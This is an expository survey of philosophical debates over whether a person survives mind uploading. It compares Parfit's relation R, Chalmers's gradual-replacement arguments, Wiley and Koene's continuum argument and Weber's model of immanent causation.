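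Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that people can survive uploading only if minds are abstract objects. A fax machine sends instructions for printing the same marks on another sheet, while the original paper stays where it is. Uploading also sends information, so Goldwater infers that it could transfer a person only if the person is information. A novelist can be satisfied if any accurate copy of her book survives, but a painter whose canvas has burned has reason to grieve even if a scan exists. The leading theories of identity, including the psychological view, treat people more like paintings than novels.

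If people are like books, two uploads pose no puzzle, because both can be instances of the same person. Olson grants this but objects that people, unlike patterns, think and change. Goldwater replies that an author can revise a novel itself, not just one copy. He also suggests that an abstract person could think by means of a physical body, much as a believer in immaterial souls can say "I run" when their body runs. He does not claim these replies are decisive.

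However, his argument does not suffice to refute the view that a person is a particular thing that can stop existing in one body and resume in another. On that view, the transmitted information causes the person to resume but is not itself the person. But a particular thing cannot be in two places at once, so anyone who holds this view needs a rule against branching and has to accept that rule's drawbacks.

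### Parfit's answer

Parfit thought these debates were about the wrong relation. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter many times, then pressing the button one day and finding himself still on Earth. The attendant explains that a new scanner records travellers without destroying them. His replica is already on Mars, and the two can talk. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days.

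This branch-line case puts the traveller in much the same position as Jake. Coseru (2024) notes in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* that it raises the same challenge as Schneider's reduplication problem. Parfit instead concludes from the case that dying while one's replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit's argument depends on fission. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. If only one half had survived, we would say the person had survived. The two patients cannot both be the original, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other, so neither is the original. But each operation went as well as it would have alone, and he asks how a double success could be a failure.

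He concludes that what matters is relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness is a matter of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is a matter of overlapping chains of such links. Parfit thinks any cause will do, including a scanner. On his account, identity is roughly relation R plus uniqueness:

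*identity = R + no branching*

Fission removes only the uniqueness, and Parfit thinks that losing it is nothing like as bad as dying.

Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the argument from nondestructive uploading. Dave stands in relation R to both BioDave and DigiDave, so an optimist can admit that DigiDave is not strictly Dave but still deny that this is bad news. The table compares this reply with the others.

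| View | Brain destroyed, one upload | Brain intact, one upload | Brain destroyed, two uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-continuer theory | Upload is Dave | BioDave is Dave | Neither is Dave |
| Psychological view with no-branching rule | Upload is Dave | Neither is Dave | Neither is Dave |
| Walker's types and tokens | Only the type survives | Type and token survive in BioDave, type alone in DigiDave | Only the type survives, in both |
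| Cerullo's branching identity | Upload continues Dave | Both continue Dave | Both continue Dave |
| Parfit's relation R | Dave has what matters | Dave has what matters, twice over | Dave has what matters, twice over |

Parfit's answer also has problems. Chalmers says it raises uncomfortable questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave. The answer implies that once DigiDave is running, BioDave should not much mind being killed, provided DigiDave lives on, but few people in BioDave's position would agree. Walker notes that even Parfit had some residual doubt about whether he would survive teletransportation.

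In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) agrees with Parfit that personal identity is not what matters, but he doesn't think psychological continuity matters either. He wants some future experiences to be *his*. Suppose a device made your brain mirror all his thoughts and sensations. You would see the flower he sees and feel what he feels, but the experience would be yours. Gäb calls what differs between the two of you the minimal self. Nobody knows what it is or what it can survive, so he considers uploading a gamble, though one that a dying person has little reason to refuse. He says he knows that his minimal self lasts from one day to the next because he keeps having experiences that are his. An upload would say the same with equal confidence, so this kind of knowledge may be less secure than it feels.

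### Is there still a reason to upload?

Chalmers uses the term "Edenic survival" for the kind of survival that people like Gäb hope for. The name refers to an imaginary Eden where the world is just as our intuitions present it. In Eden, further-fact theorists would be right, and there would be a deep fact about whether a future person was you. Chalmers is somewhat sceptical that our world has such facts. Without them, he thinks, there are only various relations between earlier and later people, none of which has absolute weight.

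Parfit thinks relation R still gives people some reason to care especially about their own futures. Chalmers suspects that we value such relations only because we take them as signs of Edenic survival. He leans towards thinking that special concern for one's own future is irrational or at best arational, though he finds it impossible to give up. People would still have other reasons to care about their futures, such as wanting their projects to succeed. If they came to care about their uploads as they do about their later biological selves, he says, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. This parity is less comforting than it sounds, because he reaches it by denying that ordinary survival gives people much of what they thought it did.

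Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, uses this problem to challenge transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, including death. They want to upload so that they themselves can live longer and better lives. Weir argues that this makes sense only on what he calls the intuitive view, that identity is an all-or-nothing further fact beyond psychological and physical continuity. But transhumanists think uploading is possible because they hold a revisionary view, that identity is just psychological or physical continuity. If Parfit is right, a person who accepts the revisionary view has no reason to value their own survival as such, and so lacks the usual reason to upload.

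The philosopher Ernest Sosa rejects Parfit's step from the revisionary view to the claim that identity doesn't matter. Someone who loves cubes and learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, he thinks people who learn that survival is non-branching continuity should value non-branching continuity. He accepts the awkward result that they should care about avoiding a double upload.

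Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because they think it prevents drunkenness may reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. This shows that people may change their values when they learn what something really is, but not that they must. Another collector might still love amethyst for its colour. The dilemma works only if people value survival because they think it involves a deep further fact. Chalmers suspects that they do, but someone could also want to live to see their children grow up, without having any view about souls.

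The revisionary view also applies to ordinary life as much as to uploading. If survival is only psychological continuity, a heart patient who takes medicine gains nothing more than that. Transhumanists who accept this should tone down their claims that death is a great tragedy. But a patient who takes medicine to preserve psychological continuity has a similar reason to upload, if the emulation would preserve as much of it. Weir objects that people who value continuity should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible. That is a good argument against becoming a superintelligence, but not against a faithful emulation, which would keep the patient's memories and character.

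Transhumanists could instead adopt the intuitive view. Weir says it would then be hard to judge which changes a person can survive, since nobody knows how to track a soul. If so, no company could honestly promise its customers that they would wake up in the computer.

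## Does it matter whether the brain is replaced gradually or all at once?

Most of the doubts about identity so far come from scan-and-copy uploading, in which the upload starts out separate from the patient's brain. Gradual uploading avoids this separation because each new part joins a working brain. Many people who would refuse scan-and-copy uploading would accept the gradual kind, but the difference between them may not matter to identity.

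### One per cent a month

Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, then another 1% a month later, and so on for 100 months. He assumes that functional isomorphs are conscious, so that Dave has the same sort of conscious states throughout. If Daveₙ is the system after *n* months, the argument runs:

1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
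2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

It follows that Dave survives as a wholly silicon system. The second premise is hard to deny, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic therefore has to attack the first premise, perhaps by saying that one of the monthly operations kills Dave. Chalmers would then divide that month's work into smaller operations, until the critic had to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so if that were true, people might be dying all the time without knowing it.

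The critic can avoid naming a fatal step by treating the argument as a sorites. In this ancient puzzle, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, though removing enough grains does. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and the operations would kill Dave slowly. He would survive almost completely from one month to the next but hardly at all over all 100 months.

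Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees. His better reply is that the critic has given no reason to think Dave is dying at all. Brains replace their matter over the years anyway, and if replacement itself is a slow death, everyone is undergoing it. He concludes that people could survive gradual uploading at least to the extent that they survive ordinary life. This argument works well against someone who thinks losing the old matter kills Dave, but less well against the biological view of identity, because metabolism replaces living tissue with living tissue, while the surgeons replace it with nonliving parts.

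### An unbroken stream of consciousness

Chalmers next shortens the procedure from years to hours and keeps Dave conscious throughout. This allows a separate argument in four steps:

1. Replacing one neuron or a small group does not interrupt consciousness, so Dave's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next.
2. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous through the whole process.
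3. If it is continuous through the whole process, there is a single stream of consciousness from start to finish.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

To answer the monthly argument, a critic must find the step that kills Dave, whereas this argument gives a positive reason to think that he lives. Chalmers says that denying any of its steps is uncomfortable. The fourth is the easiest to question. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers allowed that a single stream might conceivably have different subjects at its start and finish, as if souls could swap in and out of it. He still thinks continuity of consciousness may be the best guide to identity that people have, even if it is fallible.

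People also survive dreamless sleep, which seems to interrupt the stream of consciousness. The philosopher Barry Dainton argues that someone's last experience before sleep and first experience on waking belong to the same subject if they would have been part of one stream had the sleeper been conscious in between. He therefore thinks that gradual uploading preserves identity, because there is always either a stream of consciousness or the potential for one, and that destructive scan-and-copy uploading does not. Chalmers is unsure that this test works, because an interruption may itself end one subject and begin another, even if there would have been a single subject without it.

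### Speeding up the procedure

If Dave can survive an upload that takes hours, it is hard to see why he could not survive one that takes minutes, or seconds. Chalmers concedes that at the highest speeds the surgeons would replace such large pieces of brain from moment to moment that continuity of consciousness would be less secure. But he sees no obvious place to stop before the limit, which is instant uploading, where they replace the whole brain at once. This gives optimists an argument of their own:

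1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.

The conclusion contradicts that of the argument from nondestructive uploading, so at least one of the arguments must be unsound. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to reject the second premise and argue that the intermediate systems help pass identity along. In gradual uploading, each new part joins a system that is already Dave, while instant uploading has no such system for the new parts to join.

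People often reason this way about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. Most would call the result the same ship, even if the work took only days, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers warns against relying on the comparison, because whether something is the same ship seems to be partly a matter of words, while whether Dave is alive does not. A pessimist who uses this reply still needs to explain what the intermediate stages contribute.

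### Wiley and Koene's two spectrums

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual and scan-and-copy uploading either both preserve identity or both fail to. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that every procedure ends with the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They also introduce an intermediate case, instantaneous replacement, in which an artificial neuron settles beside each biological one and learns its behaviour. A master switch then makes all the artificial neurons take over at once.

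They argue that instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy uploading both move the work of the neurons, and differ only in how far. Scan-and-copy uploading might put the new brain across the room or light years away. Instantaneous replacement also moves the work, even though it seems to leave the brain where it was, because an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. The centres of the two are about 10 to 100 microns apart, and over a whole brain these shifts add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

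Anyone who thinks the distance matters faces a dilemma. If there is a sharp cutoff, moving the new brain slightly further away, past the cutoff, would make the upload a different person. If identity changes gradually with distance, some uploads would be 70% the original person and 30% somebody new, and Wiley and Koene cannot see what it would mean to bring a fraction of a new person into existence.

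Replacement can happen at any speed from gradual to instantaneous. Replacing a human brain would take about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, and one day at a million a second. Wiley and Koene think a cutoff or a blend is just as hard to defend here. They also suspect human bias, because the distances that feel safe are those too small for people to see.

Wiley and Koene argue that the dilemma only resembles a sorites. Everyone agrees that a large mound of sand is a heap and a single grain is not, so there must be a transition between them. In the uploading case, people dispute whether the two ends differ at all. Until someone shows that they do, Wiley and Koene apply Occam's razor and reject any link between identity and speed or distance, because no measurement could ever detect one. They recommend optimism about both procedures.

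The fact that the end products are identical proves less than they suppose. A perfect forgery could match a banknote to the last atom and still be a forgery because of its history. Chalmers and his twin also match without being one person. Their use of Occam's razor also threatens their own optimism. No measurement could detect that an upload *is* Dave, either, so a strict rule against undetectable facts would rule out all facts about survival. The dilemma about cutoffs is harder to answer, because an answer requires some difference between fast and slow replacement that could plausibly matter to identity.

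### Weber's reply

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), the philosopher Clas Weber argues that the speed of replacement can matter for ordinary objects such as cars and trees. A car that gets a few new parts at each service is still the same car, but if the mechanics discarded all its parts overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the result would be a different car. If the rate of replacement matters for cars and trees, Wiley and Koene, who deny that it matters for people, need to explain why people are an exception.

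Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters only as a sign of how much immanent causation there is, meaning how far an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A ball is red and round now largely because it was red and round a moment ago. If someone collected the dust of a ruined Michelangelo statue and put every grain back in its old position, Weber says the result would be a replica, because the old statue's states would not have caused the new one's in the right way.

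A newly fitted part reduces immanent causation at first, but after it has worked in the object for a while it becomes one of the object's old parts. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts that all contribute equally to its next state. New parts count as old after three units of time, and the level of immanent causation is the proportion of parts that are old. If someone replaces *r* parts per unit, then at time 10 only the parts from the last three units are still new, so in the cases he considers:

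*level = (100 − 3r) ÷ 100*

| Parts replaced per unit | Time to replace all 100 | New parts | Old parts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 3 | 97 | 97% |
| 5 | 20 units | 15 | 85 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 units | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| All at once (just after the swap) | None | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Weber's paper misprints the first three levels as 0.97%, 0.85% and 0.7%. When ten parts are replaced per unit of time, no original parts remain by time 10, but 70 of their replacements already count as old. An object can therefore replace all its matter and still keep a high level of immanent causation. Instant replacement scores zero because the object's next state depends entirely on parts that have never worked in it before, and no old parts remain to absorb them. Scan-and-copy uploading has the same defect. Weber concludes that gradual uploading turns the original brain into a silicon one, whereas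 the other procedures destroy it and supply another.

In this model, a procedure can fail even if it isn't instantaneous. The shortfall is the time a part takes to become old divided by the time the whole replacement takes, so replacing all 100 parts within three units also brings the level down to zero. If an artificial neuron took an hour to become part of a brain, a one-day upload would end at about 96% and a one-hour upload at zero. But nobody knows whether the right figure is an hour, a month or the time it takes a neuron to fire once. Weber gives a reason why speed could matter, but no way to determine how slow the replacement must be.

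Weber's conclusion also assumes a narrow version of the psychological view, which he calls arguably the standard one. On this version, a person survives only if their mental life continues in the same piece of mental hardware. On the wide version, any cause of that continuity is enough, as Parfit thought, so someone who holds it could accept everything Weber says about cars and still agree to be uploaded by scanning. Weber adds that the biological view of identity may also favour gradual uploading, since it can leave the rest of the organism alive. This advantage would apply only to patients who kept their bodies.

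Weber accepts that he has not escaped the dilemma about cutoffs. Between a high level of immanent causation and none, there must be either a sharp boundary or a range of borderline cases. But anyone who thinks that cars survive gradual but not sudden replacement already faces this dilemma, and philosophers who study vagueness have defended both options. Some hold that exact boundaries exist but nobody can know them. Weber finds it more plausible that a person survives completely above some vague threshold, so that a patient at 97% would not be 3% dead, and that borderline cases occur only below it.

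People find it harder to accept borderline cases of their own survival than of a car's. Weber thinks this is because people imagine their survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience. He argues that this limit on imagination does not make borderline survival impossible.

### Could someone die without anyone noticing?

Corabi and Schneider agree with Wiley and Koene that gradual and instant uploading either both preserve personal identity or both fail to, but they think both fail. They argue that gradual uploading involves the same impossible jump through space as instant uploading, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the isomorph comes into being. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because the system goes from wholly biological to 99% biological and 1% silicon, then to 98% and 2%, and so on. If the person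 changes location at all, the change happens one neuron at a time.

They also argue that if gradual uploading preserved continuity of consciousness, technicians could preserve it in two places at once. Chalmers doubts this, because the new parts have to work with what remains of the brain. A second set of parts that had no effect on the brain would only be a backup, and two sets that controlled it together would most naturally count as one system. He concedes that a procedure like this might eventually produce two independent people, which he would treat as a case of fission.

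Gradual uploading can also produce duplicates. Wiley and Koene point out that replacement in place could leave the original brain unharmed. Surgeons might also keep Dave's discarded neurons and reassemble them after 100 months, just as someone builds a second ship from the old planks in one version of the ship puzzle. Selective optimists therefore need an answer to fission too.

The "dramatic moment" is a fairer objection to a story by Ray Kurzweil, which Hauskeller (2012) examines in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*. A man called Jack gets cochlear implants, then implants for vision and memory, and finally has his whole brain scanned and transferred to a computer. Kurzweil argues that Jack was still Jack after each earlier change, so he should still be Jack after the last. Hauskeller objects that the earlier steps preserve Jack through a series of changes, whereas the last one copies him. He is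 right that Jack's story ends in scan-and-copy uploading, but Dave's story has no such step, because his hundredth month is just like his first.

Hauskeller's more general objection does apply to Dave. Hauskeller thinks arguments from small steps are always fallacious because they imply that change is not real. If someone cools water from 20 °C one degree at a time, no single degree seems likely to matter, but eventually the water freezes. A self might also have a critical point, and Dave could pass it without anyone noticing, because a different self with all the same mental qualities could take his place. *Downloading Hauskeller*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a portrait that changes too slowly for anyone to see, until it shows a different man.

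"Always" is too strong. If every operation preserves Dave's identity, then all of them together do too. But Hauskeller is right that even a tiny operation could fail to preserve it.

In both analogies, however, people can eventually observe the change, because ice is hard and the finished portrait looks like somebody else. Dave's functional organisation stays the same at every step, so a critic needs to name something else that could reach a critical point. This could be the amount of living tissue on a biological view, or the level of immanent causation on Weber's. Without such a theory, there is no more reason to think Dave died during an operation than in his sleep the night before.

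### Surgery on a silent brain

Some people favour gradual uploading because they think awareness must continue without a break. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth tests this idea against a real medical procedure. To treat aneurysms deep in the brain, surgeons can cool a patient to 10 °C and stop the heart and blood flow. Neurons stop communicating for up to an hour. The surgeons then rewarm the patient, and Hayworth cites hundreds of reports of people who went on to live high-functioning lives. He imagines a man who refuses the operation when it is new because he doubts that anyone could come back after an hour without brain activity. The man dies when his aneurysm bursts.

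If these patients survive, survival does not require continuous brain activity. This does not undermine Chalmers's four-step argument, because he claims only that an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for survival, not that it is necessary. But it removes one common reason to think scan-and-copy uploading must be fatal. Dainton could still say that the patients survive, if their consciousness would have formed a single stream had their brains stayed active.

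The operation is consistent with the view that personal identity requires the same brain. The surgeons cool and rewarm one brain, which keeps its structure throughout, so the patient's earlier brain states help cause the later ones. In the upload Hayworth imagines for 2110, by contrast, technicians set a woman's brain in plastic resin and destroy it as they scan it.

Hayworth thinks the two cases are alike in what matters because he identifies a person with their stored memories and skills, not with their moment-to-moment awareness. He points to stroke patients who lose the whole left side of their visual world and often do not realise that anything is missing. This is good evidence that awareness is an unreliable guide to what someone has lost, but it does not show that preserving memories and skills is enough to preserve the person, since two emulations could have the same ones. A person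 who accepts Weber's view could therefore consistently agree to the aneurysm surgery and refuse the upload.
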